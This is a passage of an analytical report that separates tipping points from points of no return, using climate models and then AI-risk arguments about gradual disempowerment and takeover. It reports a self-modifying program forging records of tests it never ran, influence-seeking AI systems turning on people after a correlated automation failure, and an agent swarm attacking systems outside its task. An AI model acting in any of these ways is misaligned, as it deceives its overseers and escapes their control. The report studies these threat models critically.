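Kopp and colleagues also object that the word "point" suggests too much precision. They argue that if the AMOC had a threshold at some level of greenhouse gases, identical emissions should always produce the same result, even if scientists didn't know where the threshold was. In at least some models, identical emissions produce different results. Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022), in *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, ran a NASA climate model ten times with the same moderate emissions. After 400 years, the circulation was active in eight runs and had shut down in two. The difference came from chance variations in how sea ice drifted and melted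 in the Irminger Sea, off Greenland.

Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, found the same kind of split in a simpler model. The circulation survived under low emissions, collapsed in every run under high emissions, and collapsed in only some runs under intermediate ones. In their account, the strong circulation loses its stability at a certain level of carbon dioxide but can persist for centuries afterward, so runs that start out almost alike end up in very different states. They describe a "tipping window" rather than a sharp tipping point.

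This supports Kopp and colleagues on forecasting, because nobody could predict from a carbon dioxide level inside the window whether the AMOC will collapse. There may still be a bifurcation, and Kopp and colleagues accept that the split runs are consistent with one. The lake equation has an exact threshold at 0.385, but a lake at 0.38 in stormy weather will still tip at an unpredictable time.

Their remaining complaint about the science is that people confuse policy targets with properties of the climate. Governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C largely because of the expected economic harm and the danger to vulnerable places. Physicists had not found a threshold there, yet Kopp and colleagues collected many references to "the 1.5 °C tipping point". In interviews and surveys from 2017, participants in the international climate negotiations often made the same mistake. (Kopp and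 colleagues also doubt that warnings about tipping points get people to act, which is a separate question.)

Tim Lenton told Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established", and that the critics had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term, while Kopp said that using the framing is a choice. These statements are compatible, because whether a lake has two stable states doesn't depend on whether writers choose to call changes in both lakes and food waste "tipping points".

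Grist also quotes the climate scientist James Hansen, who warned in 2005 of tipping points "beyond which there is no redemption". That is a claim about a point of no return. Kopp and colleagues recommend that writers say whether they are using "tipping point" loosely, as a synonym for "point of no return", or as a claim about feedback.

Abrams and colleagues, who include Lenton, answer the critics by narrowing the definition. A change that lacks one of the three properties may be important, but they no longer call it a tipping point. The spread of smartphones doesn't qualify, because it had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold. Gradual warming doesn't qualify either, because it lacks self-reinforcing feedback. They answer the complaint about false precision by arguing that thresholds are surfaces, so any single number would be misleading.

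The narrowing is an improvement, but the article doesn't apply it consistently. Its table of examples still gives the AMOC a threshold of about 4 °C. The table also lists electric cars as a tipping system, and its evidence for a threshold is an S-curve, in which sales start slowly, speed up and level off. An S-curve, which smartphone sales also followed, is weak evidence of a threshold. If the share s of people who own a product grows at the rate s(1 − s), because owners persuade non-owners, then it follows an S-curve from any starting point, however small, and there is no threshold below which the product fails to spread.

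In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra prefer to define a tipping *event* rather than a tipping point, because a system can cross a threshold without tipping straight away, or tip without the forcing crossing any threshold. They also reject irreversibility as a criterion, because a system that responds slowly can fail to retrace its path when the forcing is reversed, even if it has no tipping point. In their definition, a tipping event occurs when a self-amplifying feedback moves a system out of a regime in which it responds roughly in proportion to the forcing and into a different regime of that kind, where it stays for at least as long as the change took.

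To test for this, they fit a simple proportional model to the data and check whether it fails lastingly. In one climate model, a proportional model fitted to the AMOC under intermediate emissions was wrong by more than 5 million cubic metres of water per second under high emissions, and they attribute the gap to a known feedback involving salt. The test works only after the fact, and a badly chosen proportional model can give the wrong answer, as one of theirs did. The test would also count as tipping points some changes that reverse as soon as conditions do, which Abrams and colleagues would probably exclude.

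### Borrowing the term for AI

Alfour's soft point of no return would need more argument to meet the stricter definitions. Even if relying on AI leaves people less able to manage without it, this feedback might be too weak to sustain itself, like the one in the Arctic. If every 10 points of extra dependence lead to another 3, the loop gain is 0.3, and an initial 10-point rise grows to about 14 points and stops. If every 10 points lead to another 11, dependence keeps growing with no further push. "The more we use it, the more we need it" describes both cases, so anyone who claims a tipping point has to argue that the gain reaches 1. They also have to explain what would keep society in the new state if AI became expensive again.

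The confusion over 1.5 °C could easily recur with AI. If a law applied to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, that amount would be a policy benchmark, and passing it need not change how AI or society behaves. A tipping point might also depend on how fast AI capability grows rather than on whether it reaches a particular threshold. If institutions take time to adapt, a society might cope with a given capability that arrives over 20 years but not with the same capability arriving over five, just as x can follow λ when λ changes slowly but not when it changes quickly.

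The term is also less well supported here than for lakes. Abrams and colleagues rate thresholds as weakest in social systems, because people can anticipate and move them. Börner and Dijkstra leave systems that combine people and technology to future work.

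## Whether one threshold can be crossed without the other

A system can pass a tipping threshold while people still have time to bring it back. People can also lose their last chance to prevent a disaster in a system that has no tipping threshold. A few small models are enough to show both possibilities and to calculate how much time can separate the tipping point from the point of no return.

### Time left after a bifurcation

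The lake equation loses its clear state at an exact level of nutrients, but the lake doesn't turn murky at that instant. Li, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, worked out how long such a delay lasts. Their equation is

dX/dτ = −λX² + p₀ − Vτ

Here X is the state of the system, τ is time, and p₀ − Vτ is a condition that the system depends on, which starts at p₀ and worsens at a constant speed V. The constant λ is the curvature of the bifurcation, meaning how sharply the curve of resting states bends. (It has nothing to do with the λ that Ashwin and colleagues use for a control parameter.)

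While the condition is above zero, the system has a stable state at X = √((p₀ − Vτ)/λ) and a dividing point equally far below zero. When the condition reaches zero, the two meet in a fold bifurcation and vanish. X then falls, slowly at first because both terms on the right-hand side are still close to zero.

To find out how long this lasts, Li and colleagues substitute X = u′/(λu), where u is a new quantity and u′ is the rate at which it changes. If s is the time since the bifurcation, the equation becomes

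u″ = −λVs × u

This is Airy's equation, which mathematicians solved long ago, with time measured in units of (λV)^(−1/3). For a system that followed its stable state up to the bifurcation, u first reaches zero 2.338 of these units afterwards. Since u is in the denominator of X, X runs off to minus infinity at that moment, which Li and colleagues call the point of no return. It comes after the bifurcation by

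2.338 × (λV)^(−1/3)

With λ = 1 and V = 0.001, the gap is about 23.4 units of time. With V = 0.008 it is about 11.7, so the gap halves when the condition worsens eight times as fast.

Someone who improves the condition during the gap can save the system, but the longer they wait, the more they have to improve it. If they return the condition to some level p and hold it there, with λ = 1, the new dividing point is −√p, and the system recovers only if X is still above it.

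| Time since the bifurcation (λ = 1, V = 0.001) | State X | Level the condition must exceed to save the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 16.5 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 20 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 23 | −2.6 | 6.9 |

Only a group that can improve the condition instantly and without limit therefore has the full 23.4 units. A group that can at best restore the condition to 0.01, its level ten units before the bifurcation, has 16.5 units.

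Li and colleagues describe experiments in which biologists repeatedly dilute a yeast culture. If they dilute it too much, the yeast can't reproduce fast enough and the population starts to crash, but the biologists can save it by adding enough cells at any time before it dies out. Even after that, they could start again with a spare flask of yeast, so the loss of that population need not be final for them.

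People may have more influence after a bifurcation than before it. In *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point*, Nishikawa and Ott (2014) simulated a system that loses its stable state and ends up in one of two others, one desirable and one not. Pushing it towards the desirable state before the bifurcation was pointless, because random noise could undo the push as the system passed through the bifurcation. Afterwards, a single well-timed push between 3 and 10 times the size of the noise gave a 90 per cent chance of success. At some noise levels, the period in which a small push was enough began some time after the bifurcation. But choosing the right push requires an accurate model of the system, and Nishikawa and Ott say nobody had one for the climate.

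### Overshoot

Conditions that return to safety usually get worse, level off and then gradually improve. If they cross a tipping threshold and later come back below it, this is called an *overshoot*. Whether the system tips depends on how far past the threshold conditions go and for how long.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a rule for this. It is easy to check in the equation above with λ = 1. Let the condition follow the parabola ct² − R, so that it is at its worst at time 0, when it is R past the threshold. In the borderline case between recovery and collapse, X moves along the straight line X = −√c × t. The left side of the equation is then −√c and the right side is −ct² + ct² − R, which is just −R, so the borderline is where R = √c. The condition spends a time t_e = 2√(R/c) past the threshold,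 and combining the two gives

R × t_e² = 4

An overshoot of 0.01 can therefore last up to 20 units, and one of 0.04 up to 10. Going four times as far past the threshold halves the time available. For other systems, the rule is an approximation that works when conditions change slowly. The 4 is then replaced by a number that depends on how fast the system recovers from small disturbances near its threshold.

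The same paper tests the rule on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the region keeps reflecting more than about 53 per cent of sunlight. The monsoon survived when this share exceeded the threshold by 2 percentage points for a while, but shut down when the share exceeded it by 3 points for slightly longer. In a noisy system, random fluctuations can also cause tipping, so staying within the rule's limit makes tipping less likely but doesn't rule it out.

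Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the rule to global warming. In their version, a system does not tip if

χ < 16τ²/t_e²

where χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which warming finally settles, and t_e is again the time spent past the threshold. The symbol τ now stands for the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at that final level. If χ is 1, a system that recovers in 50 years can spend almost 200 years past its threshold, but a system that recovers in 5 years can spend only about 20.

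One climate study modelled two slow systems, a polar ice cap and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), and two fast ones, the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest. With an assumed threshold of 2 °C, the ice cap survived a peak of 3 °C if warming fell back to 1.5 °C within 400 years. With an assumed threshold of 4 °C, the AMOC survived a peak of 6 °C if warming fell back to 1.5 °C within 1,200 years. The monsoon and the forest could stay past their thresholds for only decades, or even a few years, without tipping.

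Duration matters so much that a higher peak is sometimes safer. In the AMOC model, the circulation collapsed after an overshoot of 1 °C when warming took about 3,500 years to settle, but not after an overshoot of 2 °C when warming settled in 1,150 years. A peak of 5 °C followed by a return to 1.5 °C within 120 years killed the forest but not the ice cap, while a peak of 3.5 °C with a return over 350 years melted the ice cap but left the forest intact.

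Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the point of no return for a slow system lies beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on how slowly the system responds, how fast people can reduce warming, and where warming settles. An ice cap's response depends on physics, but the speed of the reduction depends on technology and politics. Ritchie and colleagues warn that reducing warming from 5 °C to 1.5 °C in 120 years may not be possible with available technology.

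These models are very simple, and all but the monsoon model have a single equation. The AMOC may also be more sensitive to rapid warming than they suggest, since fast warming collapsed it at about 2 °C in the climate model van Westen and colleagues used. The simple models do show that crossing a threshold and being committed to the consequences are different events, but their figures for how long an overshoot can safely last are much less reliable.

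Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox cover more of the climate in a newer estimate in *ESD Ideas*. They expect fourteen parts of the climate to tip if warming settles somewhat above 4 °C, but only three if the world spends no more than 100 years above 1.5 °C. Coral reefs would tip in nearly every case, because they respond quickly and have a low threshold. The researchers assume that the curve of resting states bends equally sharply in all fourteen parts, because they lack data on how the parts differ.

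### When decisions take time to work

All of this assumes that someone starts early enough for conditions to turn round in time. The 23.4 units in the equation of Li and colleagues, for example, apply only if conditions improve as soon as someone decides to improve them. If a decision takes 40 units to take effect, the last useful decision comes 40 − 23.4 = 16.6 units *before* the bifurcation. It comes 28.3 units before with V = 0.008, and 23.5 units before with V back at 0.001 for the weaker group that can only restore the condition to 0.01.

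So the two thresholds can come in either order in the same system. The tipping threshold comes first if the response time is shorter than 23.4 units, and the point of no return comes first if it is longer. In the second case, the system still looks healthy when it passes the point of no return. At 16.6 units before the bifurcation, the stable state still exists, and a small disturbance shrinks by half in about three units.

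Climate policy has long delays of this kind. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) separates two of them. After a decision to act, emissions take time to start falling because of technological, economic and institutional obstacles. The concentration of greenhouse gases then takes more time to start falling because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. The paper defines the point of no return as the last time at which the concentration can start to fall and still bring the climate back to safety. The last useful decision has to come earlier than that by the sum of both delays.

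### A last chance without a tipping point

A point of no return doesn't need a bifurcation. Suppose a hazard starts at zero, rises by one unit a month and causes a disaster if it goes past 60. A brake will stop the rise but takes 18 months to build, so people must start building it by month 42. If the brake takes 6 months, they have until month 54.

The hazard rises at the same rate at 50 as at 10, so there is no feedback to push it past a tipping point, and nothing about it changes in month 42.

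Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, did a much more elaborate calculation of the same kind. They asked how late the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67 per cent chance of being less than 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures in 2100.

The researchers began with 34 climate simulations in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. From the average warming in each later year, they worked out how temperature responds to a single burst of *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Forcing depends on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, but the temperature response is linear, so twice the forcing produces twice the warming. They could therefore calculate the warming from any path of emissions by adding up the responses to each year's forcing. To check the method, they used it to predict the warming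 in simulations where carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year, and the predictions matched well. Finally, they added random variation so that the model's results spread out about as much as those of the full climate models.

A linear response of this sort has no tipping point, because no amount of forcing can push it into a second stable state. The point of no return comes from the assumptions about policy. Emissions grow by 1 per cent a year without a new policy, while a new policy raises the share of renewable energy, which was 14 per cent in 2015, by a fixed number of percentage points every year. The switch to renewables takes 43 years at 2 points a year and about 17 years at 5 points.

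| Policy (estimates from 2018) | Chance of staying below 2 K | Latest year to start |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 67% | 2035 |
| Renewable share rises 5 points a year | 67% | 2045 |
| 2 points a year, and large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century | 67% | 2042 |
| 2 points a year, with less tolerance for risk | 95% | 2022 |
| 2 points a year, with more tolerance for risk | 50% | 2040 |
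| All emissions stop at once | 67% | 2051 |

These dates are 2018 estimates and need updating before anyone uses them to plan policy. Even in 2018, Aengenheyster and colleagues thought the dates might be slightly too late, because the model treats gases other than carbon dioxide crudely and allows warming to exceed 2 K temporarily before 2100.

Faster emissions cuts, carbon removal and a different attitude to risk shift the deadline by between 5 and 16 years, although the climate's response is the same in every case. The chance of success also falls gradually, from 95 per cent for a start in 2022 to 50 per cent for a start in 2040. A start that is too late for 2 K may still be in time for 2.1 K, so the deadline marks when one particular target slips out of reach and doesn't measure how bad the consequences would be.

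The real climate may well have tipping points, and a linear model can't rule them out. The calculation shows only that a point of no return can exist without a tipping point. Van Zalinge and colleagues make this especially clear with two versions of a simple model of the planet's energy balance. One has two fold bifurcations, and the other, which differs only in how much sunlight a warm planet reflects, has none. The same definition of the point of no return applies to both, since it depends on whether the available cuts can keep the temperature below a chosen limit.

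### When turning back fails or does harm

Some of the cases above assume that a system recovers once people restore good conditions. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) examines when this is true. Its main example is a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. If conditions for the plants improve slowly, the grazers multiply and keep the plants short, but if conditions improve too quickly, the plants outgrow the grazers. Rabbits, for instance, avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators, so the bushes grow further and the rabbits have even less to eat. The grazers eventually die out, even though a stable state with plenty of them existed the whole time.

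This is rate-induced tipping. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) reports a similar effect in ecosystems that evolve. Rapid change can tip them before conditions reach the tipping threshold, though they are less vulnerable if they evolve quickly. People who watch only for the threshold can therefore lose such a system while they still think it is safe.

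O'Keeffe and Wieczorek test whether reversing a change helps by comparing two versions of each change. In one, the condition changes and stays changed. In the other, it changes and then returns along the same path at the same speed.

| Their term | If the condition stays changed | If the condition goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Point of tracking | The system does not tip | The system does not tip |
| Point of return | The system tips | The system does not tip |
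| Point of no return | The system tips | The system tips |
| Point of return tipping | The system does not tip | The system tips |

Each "point" is a combination of how far and how fast the condition changes, not a moment in time. A point of no return in this sense means only that one particular reversal fails, and a quicker one might still succeed. The term is therefore narrower than "point of no return" as this report defines it, which takes into account everything the group could do.

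In the model of plants and grazers, reversing the change worked best when the change had been quick, because the grazers had not yet collapsed when the reversal began. When the change was somewhat slower, but still too fast for the grazers, they collapsed while the condition was still rising, and the reversal came too late. A slower change can therefore leave less chance of rescue, even though a very slow one would have done no harm.

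Return tipping can happen in the equation from Ashwin and colleagues because the system tips if the control parameter rises too fast but never tips when it falls. Suppose people lower the parameter from 10 to 0 as a precaution. The system adjusts without tipping. If they later decide the precaution was unnecessary and raise the parameter back to 10 over 5 units of time, the system tips. It would not have tipped if they had left the parameter at 0 or taken 20 units of time to raise it.

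O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found many cases of return tipping in a modified fold equation, whose stable state moves sideways as the parameter changes. They found none in the model of plants and grazers, so their evidence for return tipping is purely mathematical. It is still a reason not to assume that every reversal will rescue the system. A group that can restore the old conditions has still passed its point of no return if every way of restoring them would tip the system or leave it tipped.

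### The four combinations

Li and colleagues' equation alone can produce all four combinations of the two thresholds. The third column uses λ = 1 and V = 0.001, and the outcome in question is the system's collapse.

| Tipping threshold crossed? | Point of no return passed? | In the equation | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 units before the bifurcation, when decisions take 40 units to work | The hazard in month 30, with an 18-month brake |
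| No | Yes | 10 units before the bifurcation, when decisions take 40 units to work | The hazard in month 50, with an 18-month brake |
| Yes | No | 10 units after the bifurcation, when people can restore conditions at once | The ice cap at 3 °C, if people can bring warming back to 1.5 °C soon enough |
| Yes | Yes | 30 units after the bifurcation | The Amazon forest after the 5 °C peak, if the aim was not to lose it |

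Someone who thinks the two thresholds are the same can reply, as with the paddler going flat out, that a system combined with the best available control has its own boundaries. On this view, a point of no return is the edge of the capture basin, which is mathematically the same kind of object as a boundary between two basins of attraction.

This is correct when chance plays no part. In the brake example, let h be the level of the hazard and b the number of months of building left. If people build as fast as they can, the hazard stops at h + b, and the disaster happens if that is more than 60. The line h + b = 60 divides the possible situations into two basins.

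But the boundary still depends on the controls. Cutting b from 18 to 6 moves the deadline from month 42 to month 54, though the hazard rises as before. In the equation of Li and colleagues, the bifurcation comes at the same time for all three groups, but the last useful decision does not. It comes 23.4 time units after the bifurcation for a group with instant and unlimited control, 16.5 units after it for the weaker group, and 16.6 units before it for a group with unlimited control whose decisions take 40 units to work.

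A boundary of this kind also need not be a tipping point as Abrams and colleagues define the term, because it can exist without reinforcing feedback, as in the brake example. When the outcome is uncertain, the boundary's position depends on how much risk people accept. With the renewable share rising 2 percentage points a year, the deadline for limiting warming to 2 K was 2022 for a 95 per cent chance of success and 2040 for a 50 per cent chance. Facts about the climate do not determine which chance people should insist on.

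If conditions are fixed and a group can't affect the system, the two boundaries coincide for that group, because the outcome depends only on which basin of attraction the system is in. Anyone who infers "it is too late" directly from "the system has tipped" is therefore assuming that nobody can do anything useful in the time that remains.

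## AI arguments that join the two thresholds

In the examples so far, the system that tips is separate from the people who might rescue it, so the system can change a lot while their options stay the same. People can still dig the sediment out of a murky lake, for instance. The best argument for treating the two thresholds as one starts from a case where the system and its rescuers are not separate. If AI gradually takes over the work, spending and decisions through which people steer society, then people's own ability to act declines, and any feedback that speeds up the decline also reduces their options.

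### Influence as the thing that tips

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this argument for the economy, culture and the state. They think these systems serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without people. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and about 70 per cent of output is consumer spending, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, people might still vote and boycott companies, but governments and firms would have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them.

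"Gradual Disempowerment" describes several reinforcing feedbacks. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, and the shortage of trained people then makes the switch to AI more likely. According to the paper, the result could be "an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". The paper doesn't name a level at which the decline starts to sustain itself, and its conclusion doesn't need one, because influence could fall gradually until the loss is irreversible. The conclusion is a claim about a point of no return, and the feedbacks are the main evidence for it.

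*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) puts more weight on thresholds. In its *accumulative hypothesis*, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fake images and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

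Kasirzadeh calls this cyberattack "the tipping point". By the definitions used in this report, the cyberattack is a push, like the storm on the lake, and the accumulated harms correspond to the nutrients. A smaller storm is enough to tip a lake with more nutrients, and likewise a cyberattack that a healthy society would survive could bring down a weakened one. This account of how a society might tip is coherent, but Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to other work and lists its warning signals as an open question.

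The claim that a collapse would be unrecoverable is a further one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without any permanent loss to humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. A better reason might be that when a civilisation collapsed in the past, its neighbours often survived, whereas a global collapse would leave no outsiders to help. Even then, someone would have to show that the survivors couldn't recover by themselves.

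### The bridging premise

Both arguments become valid with a *bridging premise*, an extra claim that connects one kind of threshold to the other. Both need the premise that every response still available to the group would fail, either because the feedback does too much damage while people are still organising or because it takes away more than they can restore at full strength.

A small model with invented numbers shows what this involves. Let D be the percentage of their present influence that people have lost. Suppose the loss grows by a tenth every year, because whoever has gained influence uses it to gain more. Suppose also that the strongest response available wins back 5 per cent of whatever influence people still hold. The yearly change in D is then

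0.1 × D − 0.05 × (100 − D)

which is zero when D is 33.3. If people have lost 30 per cent, the feedback takes another 3 points a year and they win back 3.5, so they recover. If they have lost 40 per cent, the feedback takes 4 points and they win back only 3, so they lose more every year even though they are doing all they can.

For these people, the two thresholds coincide once the response counts as part of the system. The threshold exists because the response weakens as influence shrinks. Without any response, D would grow from every starting point above zero, and there would be no threshold. Changing the response therefore moves the threshold.

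| Strongest response available | Loss beyond which it fails |
|---|---|
| Wins back 5% of remaining influence a year, starting at once | 33% |
| The same, but people need five years to organise | 21% |
| The same, starting at once, but half of every gain costs people influence somewhere else | 20% |
| Wins back 10% of remaining influence a year, starting at once | 50% |

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a response to a problem in one system can reduce people's influence in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Or suppose the government protects people from manipulative AI-generated media. It then has more power over what citizens read and believe. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from one system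 to another.

These examples show that a response can backfire, but the bridging premise requires that every available response either backfires or is too weak. Kulveit and colleagues don't go that far. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and then propose measures such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The lack of a plan matters because people can only follow a policy they can find. But it reflects what people knew in early 2025, and somebody could still come up with a plan.

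Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came closer to supplying the whole premise in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined that people had handed over most of the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, and gave two reasons why people would eventually be unable to take it back: they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them. The first reason describes a lack of options, and the second describes a response that fails because the other side is stronger.

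The second reason depends on the AI systems' goals. Christiano assumed that almost all actors in the world, most of them AIs, would oppose a rollback. But people could ask obedient AIs to help with one. The premise is therefore much easier to defend for AI systems with goals of their own. With obedient AI, it might still hold for most of humanity if a few people controlled the systems and refused to give them up.

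The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in the comments on Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Shulman thought partial loss of control would be "unstable". People whose AI is fairly well aligned would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo earlier harms, such as manipulation by social media. People who had lost the power to undo harms would go on to lose nearly all control. The model's outcomes diverge in the same way on either side of 33 per cent.

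Shulman also described an exception, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its own AI systems, and this division lasts. In that scenario, Americans would have passed a point of no return that the Japanese had not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Real societies contain people who organise against a change, or who resist because they feel pushed. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds. If people respond twice as strongly as the model first assumed, the threshold rises from 33 to 50 per cent.

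The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in that example their resistance leads governments to watch them even more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer at length. But Jedlička is right that neither paper establishes that opposition would lose. Jedlička, in turn, lists ways people might push back without showing that they would push hard enough, and nobody in this dispute has measured the strength of the opposition against the pressures it would have to overcome.

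### Altman's event horizon

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can get out, so it is a point of no return for anything that crosses it. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. "Takeoff" usually refers to a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI helps to build better AI, so saying that it has started is a claim about feedback.

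The rest of the essay supports only the claim about feedback. Altman reports that scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive, and he calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI also pays for more data centres. The premise is that AI is helping to create better AI, and the conclusion, if we take "event horizon" literally, is that there is no way back. The essay gives no reason to think that nobody could stop the research or the construction. Altman acknowledges that AI was not yet rewriting its own code without people, so in 2025 people were still part of the feedback loop and could in principle have broken it.

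On a more charitable reading, Altman probably meant that people could no longer prevent the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Altman thought that the least likely discoveries had already happened, and people can't easily unlearn a discovery. The argument works if we add the premise that no government, or group of governments, could make every company stop. It doesn't show that people can no longer affect whether superintelligence turns out well. Altman clearly thought they could, because the essay ends with a plan to solve the alignment problem first and then give everyone access.

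In *Fortune*, Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, instead explained the event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself", and defined takeoff in the same way. This applies a phrase for a point of no return to the start of a feedback loop. Starting a feedback loop is not enough to reach a tipping point, since a loop with a gain of 0.3 also feeds itself for a while and then stops.

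As evidence that Altman might be right, Kahn described an experiment with a program called the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrote its own code. Over 80 generations, its score on a programming test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The program also sometimes forged records of tests it had never run. The researchers caught this easily, because they had a record of every change to its code and the program could not alter that record. They had also restricted its internet access as a precaution. The experiment is good evidence that a program can improve itself, but people could see what was happening and kept control, so it supports the claim that we are "past the event horizon" only in Kahn's sense of the phrase.

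### Christiano's automation failure

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Christiano writes that eventually "we reach the point where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then stop behaving as intended, because they now have more to gain from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from cooperating with human institutions.

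Most arguments that join the two thresholds go from feedback to a loss of options. Christiano's goes the other way, because people's inability to recover changes how the machines behave. Its premise is that people could not recover if automation failed everywhere at once, and it concludes that automation will fail this way. The conclusion follows only if the AI systems can tell when people have become this vulnerable, they expect to do better after a catastrophe than before it, and enough of them turn against people at about the same time.

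One reader questioned these assumptions, arguing that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. The reader added that the world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Another reader replied that such failures may need little coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. AI systems might also act early because they expected people to take back their influence otherwise. These points make the scenario believable but don't establish how probable it is.

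Being unable to recover from an event is also different from being unable to prevent it. A passenger without a parachute can't recover from falling out of an aeroplane, but can keep the door shut. At Christiano's point, people could in principle still replace the untrustworthy systems or restore manual backups before anything fails. It becomes a point of no return for preventing the catastrophe only if the systems turn against people before they can make these changes, or stop people from making them. The changed incentives Christiano describes are a reason to expect the systems to turn quickly, so the charitable reading is that people would have little time to prevent the catastrophe.

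In the comments, Christiano places the last chance in the first half of the essay, where nothing has visibly failed yet. In that half, AI gets better and better at achieving whatever people can measure, while people lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. Christiano describes this period as "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom", and guesses that an overt takeover might follow about a year later. (This was not a forecast of what would probably happen. In Christiano's median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.)

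### Amodei's six to twelve months

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same flaws but greater abilities "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

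The capability would arrive between March and September 2027. A takeover wouldn't necessarily follow, because a capable swarm would also have to be misaligned and get the opportunity. Amodei doesn't identify a point of no return either, since he names nothing that people could do before then but not afterwards. A botnet that spreads from computer to computer has a reinforcing feedback, so it might have a tipping threshold, but Amodei doesn't describe one. The worry about what comes later is that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

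Journalists changed the claim when they summarised it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now", which readers could easily take as a date for the event. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, wrote that a swarm might be able to do so within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The word "unless" makes the date sound like a deadline. Three days after the essay appeared, Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that security experts doubted whether such a botnet was feasible.

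The deadline for acting depends on how long the response takes as well as on the forecast date, so the same forecast can leave plenty of time or too little. If companies need four months to put adequate safeguards in place, they must start between November 2026 and May 2027 to be ready when the capability arrives. If they need a year, they had to start between March and September 2026, and the warning came at the very end of that period or too late.

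Another sentence in the essay comes much closer to joining the thresholds. AI had been helping to build its successors, and Amodei thought that this process, "left unchecked", could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". This states the bridging premise only for the case where nobody responds, and leaves open whether a response would work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the size of the risks as "something we could change with our actions" and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible. If that is right, the most powerful way to slow AI development is unavailable, and the point of no return comes at least as early as it would if a pause were possible. Whether a pause is feasible depends on who is trying to bring it about. One company can't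 bring about a worldwide pause by itself. The leading companies and their governments might be able to, and a pause is infeasible partly because they don't want one.

### Four faulty inferences

The same few mistakes recur in these arguments, in summaries of them, and in replies to them:

- It feeds itself, so nobody can stop it.
- It will not reverse by itself, so nobody can reverse it.
- It is too late, so a visible jump must follow.
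- The trend is smooth, so there is still time.

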